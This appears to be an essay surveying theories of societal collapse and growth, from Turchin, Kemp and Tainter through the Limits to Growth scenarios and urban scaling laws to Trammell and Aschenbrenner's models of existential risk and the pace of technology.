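M measures how ready ordinary people are to join a revolt, and rises with low relative wages, urbanisation and the share of the population in their twenties. E measures competition within the elite, and F measures state debt and distrust of the government. Ψ is the product of the three, so it rises eightfold if they all double. If the state is solvent and trusted, F is close to zero, so poverty alone produces little stress. The multiplication is an assumption. If Turchin had added the terms instead, doubling them all would only double the index, and sound state finances would offer much less protection.

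In 2010, Turchin forecast in the journal Nature that instability in the United States and western Europe would peak around 2020. The American unrest of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fit the forecast, but this is only one success, and he could not have known that a pandemic would add to the strain.

Roman and Palmer (2019) modelled ancient Rome's army and the debasement of its coinage together in *Growth and Decline*. They argue that the policies needed to prevent decline required a high degree of central control, which they consider consistent with structural-demographic theory. Kemp draws almost the opposite lesson from history.

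### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp is a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a "Goliath" is a society in which some people dominate others through the threat of violence. According to Wismayer's *Humanity’s Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, he thinks Goliaths grow out of one or more of three conditions:

- **Lootable resources.** People can easily see, store and steal grain, whereas wild roots and game are much harder to tax.
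- **Monopolisable weapons.** A few people can control the supply of bronze swords, but anyone can make a wooden spear.
- **Caged land.** Deserts, seas or hostile neighbours make it hard for people to walk away from a ruler.

Whoever controls the grain store can feed armed men, who can then seize more grain. As wealth concentrates in an elite, its members compete for status, corruption spreads, and rulers put their own position ahead of the public good. The society becomes less able to cope with trouble, until a drought, rebellion or invasion brings it down.

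One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a settlement of mud-brick houses founded in what is now Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For a thousand years the houses were about the same size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then some houses grew larger and there were fewer signs of communal activity. By one estimate, inequality doubled within three centuries. People abandoned the settlement a few centuries later. The order of events fits Kemp's theory but does not prove it, because many societies lasted much longer after becoming more unequal. To show that inequality is a cause, he has to compare societies that fell with similar ones that survived.

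According to a summary of *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin Random House), more democratic societies tend to be more resilient. One reason is that wider participation brings more knowledge into decisions and makes it harder for a self-serving leader to take over. But democracies today also tend to be rich, so it is hard to tell how much of their resilience comes from voting and how much from wealth.

Kemp thinks that the world has become a single Goliath, with data and fossil fuels among its lootable resources. He thinks its most likely future is "self-termination", a worldwide collapse that people bring on themselves. Another possibility is a "Silicon Goliath", in which those in charge use algorithms and mass surveillance to crush democracy. The third is that people regain control through open democracy, in which juries of randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and then decide major questions.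 He would also cap personal wealth at $10 million and make companies and states pay for the damage they cause.

Wismayer told Kemp that this list was starting to sound like a fever dream out of Rousseau. Kemp replied that he did not want a return to hunting and gathering, for which there would not be enough land. Putting his proposals into practice is a harder problem, because on his own theory the people who would lose most from a wealth cap have the most power to prevent it.

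Critics can also challenge Kemp's claim that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. Part of his evidence is that by the end of the western empire, people under Roman rule were eight centimetres shorter than earlier trends would have predicted, and that they grew taller after it fell. In 2019 the historian Willem Jongman and colleagues also found that health worsened as the empire grew. But they found that diets had improved, and attributed the shorter stature mostly to diseases that spread through a crowded and well-connected empire. If they are right, taxation had less to do with it. In any case, Kemp expects the collapse of today's global system to be worse and last longer than earlier ones, partly because far fewer people could feed themselves without it.

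### Tight coupling

Having many connections between its parts can endanger a society even when it is fair and can afford its government. A *tightly coupled* system has so little spare stock, time or capacity that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) proposes that technical progress may inevitably make civilisation fragile in this way. That would be a version of Bostrom's vulnerable world in which civilisation could collapse without anyone using a weapon or meaning harm.

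Suppose each firm that fails brings down k others on average. If k is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) failures, including the first, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, one failure can spread through most of the network. A firm that runs down its stocks saves money immediately but raises k slightly for everybody else, so it has the same incentive as the owners of the polluting fish farms.

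In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made parts for hard drives, and computer makers on other continents soon ran short of drives. The industry recovered, which suggests k was below 1. A failure of electricity or finance could spread much further, because almost every other industry depends on them.

Connections also save lives, because a modern country with a failed harvest can import food. Rome often could not relieve an inland famine even when other regions had grain to spare, since, as Tainter notes, moving wheat 480 kilometres by wagon doubled its price. Tight coupling may therefore make local disasters rarer but a global one more likely, and a long run of good years would not reveal the higher global risk.

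Schunck and colleagues distinguish this danger from the one in their own model, where the cost of complexity directly makes a society collapse. The remedies for the two can conflict, because warehouses and backup systems lower k but cost money that a society with poor returns on complexity may not have.

### Falling populations and fast technical progress

Turchin's and Tainter's theories differ on the effects of a sudden fall in population. In Turchin's theory it relieves pressure, because scarce workers can demand higher wages, while in Tainter's it adds to the burden, because fewer taxpayers have to support the same army and officials. Wages rose and inequality fell in much of Europe after the Black Death, which fits Turchin's theory, but the plagues of the second and third centuries left Rome short of recruits and revenue, which fits Tainter's. The outcome may depend on whether the state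 cuts its costs as the population falls. The question matters now for Japan and other ageing countries, which have fewer workers each year but growing bills for pensions and care.

Turchin and Kemp also disagree about the effects of rapid technological progress. In Turchin's theory, progress makes a society more stable if it raises wages and creates good positions as fast as people train for them. A country could double its output and still become less stable if machines held down wages while universities produced more and more graduates who couldn't find the positions they had expected. Kemp is more pessimistic. New technology has given rulers better weapons and surveillance, so he expects it to make a Goliath harder to overthrow and its eventual fall more destructive.

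Tainter is the most hopeful of the three about progress, at least for a time. A new source of energy can support more complexity, as coal and oil did for the warring states of Europe, but returns then start to fall again. Returns on research also fall. Tainter cites records from seventeen American laboratories in the 1950s, where doubling research took a 450% increase in spending. He also cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who observed that if research budgets must grow by 4 to 5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, everyone will eventually have to be a scientist. A research budget that starts at 3% of the economy and grows at 4.5% a year, while the economy grows at 2%, would absorb the whole economy in about 145 years.

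That calculation assumes the researchers are people. Software that could do research would remove the shortage of scientists, though it would still need electricity and equipment. Some costs have also fallen in ways Tainter's examples would not suggest. Solar panels, for example, became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s. His theory allows for such reprieves and sets no limit on their number. Advocates of growth and advocates of a steady-state society disagree about, among other things, whether the reprieves would have to come faster and faster.

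## The case for a steady-state society

Tainter thought that new sources of energy could rescue a complex society, but only for a time. Advocates of a steady-state society want civilisation to stop expanding, so that it no longer needs such rescues, and to improve in other ways.

### Mill's stationary state

Many economists of the early nineteenth century expected growth to end. They thought profits would fall as capital accumulated, until few people had reason to invest, and that most of the population would then live in hardship. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill agreed that growth would end but not that the result had to be miserable. He thought a stationary state of capital and population would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". He disliked a society in which everyone struggled to get ahead of others, and did not want every hedgerow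 and wild pasture turned into farmland to feed a larger population that was no happier.

Mill's stationary society would pay its workers well and limit how much anyone could inherit. People would also need to have fewer children, because otherwise competition for work would keep the poorest at the lowest standard of living they would accept. Mill expected machines to go on improving in such a society, but they would shorten the working day rather than add to output, giving people more time for what he called the Art of Living.

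Mill made two exceptions. Poor countries still needed to produce more, and any country might lose its independence if it fell far behind its neighbours in wealth. The second exception is a problem for his case, because no country can be the first to stop growing if each has to keep up with its neighbours.

### Daly's rules for using resources

The American economist Herman Daly turned Mill's ideal into a programme. He wanted to limit *throughput*, the flow of energy and materials that an economy takes from nature and returns as waste. Costanza and Daly (1992) distinguish growth, which increases this flow, from development, which makes better use of it. They argue that growth cannot continue indefinitely on a finite planet but that development might, although it could have limits too.

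In a 1990 article, Daly set out two principles for renewable resources. He also had a rule for resources that do not renew themselves:

- **Harvests.** People should take no more fish, timber or water than nature replaces.
- **Waste.** They should release no more waste than the environment can absorb.
- **Non-renewable resources.** They should use up oil or minerals only as fast as they develop renewable substitutes.

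The third rule allows burning oil. Suppose a country uses 100 units of oil a year from a field that will last 40 years. If each year it adds enough wind or solar plant to supply another 2.5 units annually, and replaces plant that wears out, wind and solar will supply all 100 units a year by the time the field runs dry.

A steady state that follows the first rule is safe only if the society also keeps its stocks well above the level below which the same yearly harvest would exhaust them. In a fishery that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, for example, the stock might grow by 20% a year when it is very small and more slowly as it nears that limit. The standard equation for such a fishery gives the same yearly regrowth, 18 tonnes, for a stock of 900 tonnes and a stock of 100, so a fleet that catches 18 tonnes a year obeys the rule with either stock. But if disease kills a few fish, the larger stock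 regrows faster and recovers, while the smaller one regrows more slowly and dwindles to nothing if the fleet keeps catching the same amount.

Efficiency gains may not remove the need for such limits, though many people hope they will. In *Will Progress in Science and Technology Avert or Accelerate Global Collapse?*, Huesemann and Huesemann (2008) use a common formula in which environmental impact is population times consumption per person times impact per unit of consumption. If population grows by half and consumption per person doubles, technology has to cut the impact of each unit by two thirds to keep total impact level. They argue that this has rarely happened, because the same inventions that reduce waste also let populations grow and people consume more.

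The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett (2018) argues in *Will growth transition to collapse?* that wealth and energy are inseparable. He adds up the world's economic output over all of history and finds that from 1970 to 2015, every extra $1,000 of this total came with another 7.1 watts of energy use. The total rises every year that anyone produces anything, so if his relation holds, even an economy of constant size would need more energy each year. If that were a law of nature, Daly's steady state would be impossible, but the figures may only show that two quantities grew at similar rates for 45 years.

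### The feedback loops of *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The team had built World3, a computer model of the world's population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

Two loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. More factories produce more machinery, which people can use to build more factories. Other loops slow growth as farmland runs short, resources become harder to extract or pollution damages health and crops. These loops act after a delay, so population and industry can grow past the level the planet can support. The modellers called this overshoot.

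The decline in the best-known run happens because extracting resources takes a growing share of industry's output. Suppose industry produces 100 units a year. It uses 10 to extract resources, 60 for farming, health and other needs, and 30 for new machinery. If 25 units' worth of machinery wears out each year, industry grows. When the easy deposits are gone and extraction takes 20 units, only 20 remain for new machinery. Industry then shrinks, and extraction takes a larger share of a smaller total. The society can keep its factories going by putting less into farming and health, but then people die younger.

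Finding more resources helps less than it may seem to. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. Doubling the stock adds just 19 years. In World3, doubling the resources also lets industry grow until pollution causes the collapse instead. Later work on the model has concentrated on four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
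| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse as resources run down |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline as technology becomes costly, but no collapse |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, small families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

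The economist Robert Solow objected that the model had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less, recycle more and look for substitutes. The modellers replied that their technology scenario already assumed faster progress than history suggests, and it still ended in decline. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that value judgements are built into the scenarios of *The Limits to Growth*, which reached readers as a scientific finding. One such judgement is visible in the table, where the only scenario without a decline is also the only one in which people change their priorities.

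### How the scenarios have fared

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the 1972 scenarios with the historical record in 2008, 2012 and 2014. Each time, the business-as-usual scenario fitted best. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) used a later version of the model and ten measures, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The closest matches were business as usual 2 and comprehensive technology. In both, welfare, food and industrial output stop rising within about a decade, but only business as usual 2 ends in collapse. The stabilised world scenario fitted worst, although it was often not far off.

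These comparisons cannot yet distinguish collapse from a gentler decline. Herrington points out that the four scenarios diverge much more after 2020. Before then they all show a growing world, so a good match with past growth is weak evidence of what comes next.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings to match the past 50 years better. The total error fell by 18%, but the match for food became slightly worse and the error for human welfare doubled. The search also set the labour force at 102% of the working-age population, which is impossible. In the new run, collapse came between 2024 and 2030 because resources ran down. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and say that the model's relationships probably stop holding once a collapse begins.

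In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), the physicist Berndt Warm reran the model in January 2026 because the industrial slump it projected by 2025 had not happened. He thought the pandemic had distorted the earlier data. He raised the estimate of original resources by about a fifth so that the model's industrial output matched world motor vehicle production. This put the peak at about the present. He admitted that vehicle production could still fit any of three resource estimates, depending on what happens between 2026 and 2028. Vehicle production is also a doubtful guide to the whole economy, since people may already have enough cars.

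So far industry has kept growing. According to UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, world manufacturing expanded by 2.9% in 2024. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), writing for the International Monetary Fund, reported in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* that industrial production rose 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026, with growth in every region. The projected peak has moved repeatedly. Warm dates it to about 2010 in the original run, 2018 in a 1970s version and 2023 in Nebel's.

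The original team always said that its scenarios were not forecasts, so a late peak does not refute the general argument. But if modellers can respond to each missed date by assuming more resources, no missed date can refute it. World3 shows how growth, delays and finite stocks can together cause a collapse, though it provides little evidence that one is near.

### Why growing cities may need faster innovation

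A different argument for the steady state relies on how fast societies must innovate and not on how much copper or oil is left. It begins with Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, who compared hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They found that many quantities follow the rule

Y = Y0 N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is the quantity they measured and Y0 is a constant. If β equals 1, a city with twice the people has twice as much of the thing. If β is above 1, it has more than twice as much. Here are some of the values they found, with what each implies for a city twice as large:

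| Quantity | β | Difference per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total electricity use, Germany | 1.07 | 5% more |
| Household electricity use, Germany | 1.00 | No difference |
| Petrol sales, United States | 0.79 | 14% less |

Things that depend on people meeting, such as inventions, wages and crime, mostly have a β of about 1.1 to 1.3. Roads, cables and filling stations have a β of about 0.8, because people in a large city share them more efficiently.

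To model growth, Bettencourt and colleagues suppose that a city spends its resources Y on two things. Each resident takes R a year to maintain, and each additional resident takes E to add. So Y = RN + E(dN/dt), where dN/dt is the number of people added per year. Putting Y0 N^β in place of Y and rearranging gives

dN/dt = (Y0/E)N^β − (R/E)N

The first term is the growth that the city's resources could support if its residents needed no maintenance, and the second is the growth lost to maintenance. Dividing by N gives the growth rate per resident, (Y0/E)N^(β−1) − R/E. If β is below 1, this rate falls as the city grows, and the population levels off. If β equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the rate rises with every new resident, provided the city starts large enough to cover its maintenance.

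Growth of the third kind reaches infinity in a finite time. The arithmetic is easiest if β is 2 and maintenance is negligible, because each doubling of the population then doubles its growth rate, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 100 years, the second takes 50, the third 25 and so on. However many doublings there are, they all fit into 200 years. At other values of β above 1 the doublings shorten more slowly, but the total is still finite. Without maintenance, the equation gives the time until the population becomes infinite as

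t = E / ((β − 1) Y0 N^(β−1))

where N is the population at the start. Demand for resources would become infinite at the same moment. No real city gets that far, because it runs short of something first. It then stagnates or collapses, unless an innovation changes the terms of growth and starts a new cycle. In the formula, the time available is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so a cycle that starts with more people allows less time before the next rescue.

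New York's records show bursts of accelerating growth that became shorter as the city grew, with slower periods between them. Fitting the equation to these records gives a β of 1.09. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated the interval at a few decades for a large city.

However, the interval shrinks very slowly. At a β of 1.2, it is proportional to 1/N^0.2, so the population must grow 32-fold (2^5) to halve it. At New York's β of 1.09, the population would have to grow about 2,200-fold, and at 1.07, the figure for German electricity use, about 20,000-fold. The world population is now about 8.3 billion, roughly 32 times what it was under Augustus. If the world had behaved like a single city with a β of 1.2 since then, population growth alone would have halved the interval once in two thousand years.

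### Burnout and awakening

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) extend the city equation to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into one connected city, because people no longer need to live near each other to exchange ideas. If so, the world's output and energy use may also grow faster than its population (a β above 1), and civilisation will need innovations at shorter and shorter intervals.

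They call the point at which this becomes impossible *asymptotic burnout*. A civilisation needs time to invent and adopt a major innovation, partly because people have to learn how to use it. Once the interval between crises is shorter than that, the next innovation comes too late, and the civilisation collapses or falls back to a simpler level. It may fail sooner, because a society that controls more energy can do itself more damage. Their examples include climate change and a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the Earth. Such damage could delay an innovation when there is little time to spare.

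New sources of energy cannot sustain such a civilisation for long, because demand grows towards infinity and any source is finite. Wong and Bartlett also suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that β could rise if exchanges between machines replace those between people, who can take in only a limited amount of information.

The alternative is a *homeostatic awakening*, in which a civilisation understands where its growth is leading and deliberately puts stability and well-being first. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within safe limits. Once a civilisation recognises the danger, it must discover how to change course before it burns out. If burnout is then 200 years away and it needs 150 years to learn how to reorganise itself, it survives. If it needs 250, it burns out despite understanding the danger. Other civilisations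 may burn out without ever seeing the problem.

Wong and Bartlett offer this hypothesis as an answer to the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in such a large, old galaxy. In their account, civilisations either burn out before they can spread between the stars or awaken and no longer want to. Most would therefore last either a very short or a very long time. They say there is no evidence for the hypothesis yet.

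Their best example of a country that chose another goal is Bhutan, whose government aims to maximise "Gross National Happiness" rather than economic output. They concede that Bhutan may be a special case, since a small country with little industry was in no danger of burnout. They also list three partial awakenings: the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000.

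All three cases show that governments can act on a warning. But chemical companies found substitutes for the banned compounds, whaling was already in decline, and the nuclear powers kept enough warheads to destroy one another. None of the three required anyone to give up economic growth. The awakening that Wong and Bartlett have in mind would be far harder, because everyone would have to change the aim of the whole economy at once.

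### Whether the intervals add up to infinity

Wong and Bartlett say that if β is between 1 and 2, the intervals between innovations add up to infinity, so a civilisation that always innovated in time could in theory last for ever. If β is above 2, they say, the total is finite, so the civilisation can last only a finite time. Whether this is right depends on how much the population grows between innovations.

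Suppose first that it grows by equal steps, so that successive cycles start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion people. The intervals are then proportional to 1, 1/2^(β−1), 1/3^(β−1) and so on. Their sum is finite if the exponent β − 1 is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. Wong and Bartlett's claim is correct when growth is by equal steps.

If the population doubles with each cycle, starting at 1 billion and rising to 2, 4 and 8 billion, a β of 1.2 makes each interval 1/2^0.2, or 87%, as long as the one before. If the first lasts 50 years, the second lasts about 44 and the third 38, and the total can never exceed about 386 years. The intervals form a geometric series with a finite sum whenever β is above 1 and the population grows by a fixed ratio above 1. Even if the population met every deadline, it could not keep growing this way beyond that finite time.

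It seems more natural to assume that the population grows by the same ratio in each cycle than by the same amount. With equal amounts, it would grow by only 1% in the hundredth cycle. In the city equation without maintenance, a civilisation that always innovates after the same fraction of the interval grows by the same ratio each time. By assuming equal amounts, Wong and Bartlett make their model look safer than it is.

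Both calculations, though, vary only the population in the formula. An innovation that left Y0 and E unchanged would not help, because the population would follow the same curve to the same date. To gain time, an innovation has to lower Y0/E, which sets how fast a population of a given size can grow. If it comes halfway through an interval and halves that ratio, the next interval is as long as the last, and a larger cut makes the next interval longer. The intervals have to shrink only if each innovation lowers the ratio too little, and neither paper shows that this must happen.

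### Whether the world grows like a city

People in cities are productive partly because they live close together. *A model of urban scaling laws based on distance dependent interactions* describes the idea that closeness increases the number of possible encounters and makes dealings between people cheaper. The internet makes some encounters easier at a distance, but nobody has shown that it gives the world as a whole a β above 1. Countries do not seem to follow the same scaling rule as cities. India has about four times as many people as the United States but a much smaller economy.

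The table of exponents mostly compares large and small cities at about the same date. It may not predict growth, because a city that doubles in size need not come to resemble one that was already twice as large. Even among cities, energy use hardly rises faster than population, so a β of 1.2 fits patents and wages better than it fits the electricity a growing civilisation would need.

World population offers a more direct test. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that it had been growing faster than exponentially for centuries, roughly as the city equation predicts when β is 2. They calculated, partly in jest, that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth peaked at more than 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The population was about 8.3 billion in mid-2026, and in 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak at about 10.3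 billion in the 2080s.

If β were above 1 and nothing else had changed, growth per person should have sped up. It slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, better educated and better able to control births. In the equation, E rose because each additional person came to need a much larger investment. Wong and Bartlett allow that a civilisation might reach stability by accident, and this seems to be happening with population, since hardly any parents limited their families in order to prevent a singularity.

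Wong and Bartlett could reply that their argument concerns energy as well as people, and that machines use energy and can grow in number without any births. That is a fair point, but N would then have to include machines, and someone would need to measure β for them. Until that is done, burnout is an untested possibility, and plans should not assume it is inevitable.

### The objection from poor countries

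A steady state could leave poor countries poor. In 2023, output per person, adjusted for price differences, was roughly $23,000 worldwide and about $83,000 in the United States. If total output stopped growing, people in poor countries could reach the world average only if Americans gave up more than two thirds of their output.

Advocates have never asked every country to stop growing at once. Mill exempted poor countries, and Daly thought it absurd to ask them for sacrifices before rich ones had made any, as he wrote in a text reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Herman Daly's Economic Policy Prescriptions*. Daly wanted to hold steady the flow of energy and materials, not the value of what people produce. A hospital could still treat more patients by using better methods, and insulation could still make a house warmer on less fuel. *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, a review by Kallis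 and Hickel (2025), goes further and reports evidence that everybody could have a decent standard of living with a fraction of the energy and materials the world now uses.

That answers the objection that a steady state must keep people poor, but a decent standard of living for everyone would still mean lower consumption for many people in rich countries, and they would have to vote for it. When economies grow, governments can help the poor without taking anything away from the rich. In a steady state, more for one group usually means less for another, which could worsen the rivalries that Turchin blames for the breakdown of states.

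### The objection from weapons

Holding consumption steady does not stop weapons from improving. The American nuclear stockpile has shrunk from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000, but better guidance and fuses have made each one more likely to destroy an enemy's missile silo. Engineers achieved this with less material. A society could follow all three of Daly's rules while its laboratories worked on the next improvement, and Mill wanted the industrial arts to advance.

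The best reply is that a steady state would reduce the reasons to use weapons. States that did not need more oil, land or water each year would have less to fight over, so environmental rivalry might never lead to war in the way Waring and colleagues describe. A limit on energy would also limit some kinds of destruction. This argument is strong for wars over resources but weaker for wars that begin in fear, since a frightened state may arm itself even if it consumes little. It does not apply to a small group with a dangerous pathogen.

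A country that stops growing alone also faces the difficulty that Mill saw. If its economy stays the same size while a rival's grows by 2% a year, the rival's will be more than seven times as large after a century. If the rival then spends 2% of its output on defence, the steady country has to spend over 14% to match it. It could instead rely on allies, geography or a nuclear deterrent. Tokugawa Japan and the Pacific island of Tikopia each limited their growth for generations while they had few outside threats. A steady state among armed rivals would need an agreement that all of them trusted or defences that did not depend on the size of the economy.

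Even a worldwide agreement to hold consumption steady would leave existing arsenals on alert. Some economists argue that a civilisation that stagnates while such dangers remain is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

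## The case that stopping is more dangerous than growing

A society that stopped inventing today would keep its nuclear arsenals and its knowledge of how to engineer a virus, and any constant risk from them would eventually lead to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care about the very long run should usually want technology to advance faster. Aschenbrenner first made the case alone in 2020, and his article *The Risks of Stagnation* says that "it is stagnation that is risky". The version he published with Trammell in December 2025 is more measured, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

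### Passing through danger quickly

In the paper's simplest model, which leaves out governments and budgets, the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. A given level therefore carries the same yearly risk whenever society reaches it. Some levels are riskier than others, because the spread of methods for engineering pathogens raises δ, while better vaccines and quarantines lower it.

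Because technology passes through each level once, cumulative risk, X, can be added up level by level instead of year by year, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time society spends there:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. If it doubles, society spends half as long at each level of A, so X halves. The chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X).

Suppose that at today's speed society faces a century with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then a century at 0.3%, and almost no danger after that.

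| Speed of progress | Years until safety | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Today's | 200 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Half today's | 400 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Stopped at today's level | Never | Infinite | Zero |

Stopping takes a long time to look like a mistake. The society that stops faces a risk of only 0.1% a year, and it takes 400 years to build up as much total risk as the society that continues at today's speed. After that, its total risk keeps growing.

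Speeding up, however, raises the risk in the short term. Over the next hundred years the fast society has an 18% chance of catastrophe, compared with 10% at today's speed. After that the fast society is safe, while the society growing at today's speed still has its most dangerous century ahead. A reader of the earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, noticed this in one of its graphs, where faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a good reason to slow down.

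They also consider returning the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard rate may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if they did this often enough, one would presumably end in disaster.

All this assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to make X finite. If X is infinite, a temporary burst of progress changes nothing, although permanently faster progress might make X finite. But this model gives no reason to expect that better technology will lower the hazard rate at all.

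### Why richer societies may buy more safety

The second model supplies a reason. An imaginary planner, who decides for the whole world, chooses how much consumption to give up for safety:

C = Ax

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

A is now the most that people could consume, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The constant δ̄ sets the general level of danger, α measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to technology, and β measures how strongly it responds to x.

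For the model to work, β must be greater than α. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so if technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If society also halves x, consumption returns to its original level and the hazard rate falls to half its original level, so better technology lets people become safer without becoming poorer.

They also become more willing to pay. The value of an extra 1% of consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's γ of 1.5, an extra 1% is worth half as much to a society that is four times as rich. But taking it by raising x also raises the hazard rate by β%, which puts the whole value of the future, v, at slightly greater risk. The planner chooses x so that the gain and the loss are equal:

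C^(1−γ) = βδv, or δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

If γ is above 1, people's wellbeing has an upper limit however much they consume, so v has one too. Once v is close to its limit, each fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard rate the planner will accept.

In a poor society, an extra 1% of consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, so the planner sacrifices no consumption and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, as society grows richer, the planner begins to give up consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Expecting faster growth also leads the planner to give up more now, because there is a better future to protect.

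The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1% a year today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2050 and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Neither figure is a forecast, since today's rate comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see.

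In the long run the simulated hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Meanwhile x falls by 1.2% a year, or about 70% each century, until nearly all of society's potential output goes to safety. This resembles Tainter's account of societies that have to spend more and more on solving their problems, except that people here still become 0.8% richer each year. If γ were 1 or less, catastrophe would be certain because the hazard rate would never fall fast enough, but most estimates macroeconomists use are above 1.

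### Steady consumption and steady technology

These results are much worse for technological stasis than for a steady-state society. Suppose people hold their consumption constant but technology keeps improving. Putting x = C/A into the formula for the hazard rate gives

δ = δ̄C^β A^(α−β)

With the simulation's values, the hazard rate now falls by 2% a year, as fast as technology advances. If it starts at 0.1%, cumulative risk is 0.001/0.02, or 0.05, and the chance of surviving is 95%. In this model, a society that stopped raising its consumption today and spent every later gain on safety would be much safer than one that followed the planner's advice.

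Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge something similar in an appendix, where they show that under some assumptions concern for the future can justify ending the growth of consumption. But someone has to keep improving the technology. In the model, technology advances by 2% a year whatever people do. In reality, companies pay for much of the world's research because they expect to sell more. People would also have to go centuries without a rise in their standard of living.

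Progress that continues but slows may not be enough either. If technology grew in proportion to t^k, where t is time, instead of by a steady percentage, the simulated planner would need k above 5 to have any chance of lasting for ever. This means technology would have to improve more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubled.

The best argument for stasis comes from a counterexample in the same paper. It again sets δ = Ax, but x now falls over time, however advanced technology is and whatever any planner decides. The fall in x might represent treaties or habits of caution that improve with age. In the paper, x is (1 + t)^−2. For a realistic scale, suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year, x falls as (1 + t/100)^−2, and A grows as (1 + t/100)^k, with t in years.

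| k | Growth in technology over 900 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 90% |
| 0.5 | About threefold | 82% |
| 0.9 | About eightfold | 37% |
| 1 | Tenfold | Zero |

When k is 1 or more, danger grows too fast for treaties and habits to catch up. Faster progress then makes survival impossible, and stasis is the safest choice.

Defenders of stasis who rely on this example would have to explain why safety should keep improving without new technology. In the example, x falls to one hundredth of its starting value after 900 years. States might reduce the danger of nuclear war that much by dismantling their arsenals. It is harder to see how they could do so for engineered pathogens, because the knowledge of how to make them would remain and a society in stasis could not invent better vaccines.

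### When invention itself is the danger

The economist Charles Jones, who compares risky invention to Russian roulette, assumes that all the danger comes from making discoveries. Suppose every doubling of technology has a 2% chance of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving ten doublings is then 82%, whether they take a hundred years or a thousand. A society that stops after five has a 90% chance of surviving and faces no further danger. In Jones's model, the planner eventually stops if γ is above 1.

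Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the yearly hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. If progress goes twice as fast, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so total transition risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Speed therefore makes no difference when ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, but going twice as fast doubles the total risk when ζ is 2. The latter could happen if researchers had no time to learn from one dangerous experiment before starting the next.

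If the planner also spends on safety, going faster can lower the risk even at some values of ζ above 1. One reason is that a single precaution can cover several experiments at once. Monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses, for example, protects it from every laboratory in the area, however many there are. But each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their formula overstates how much protection experiments can share.

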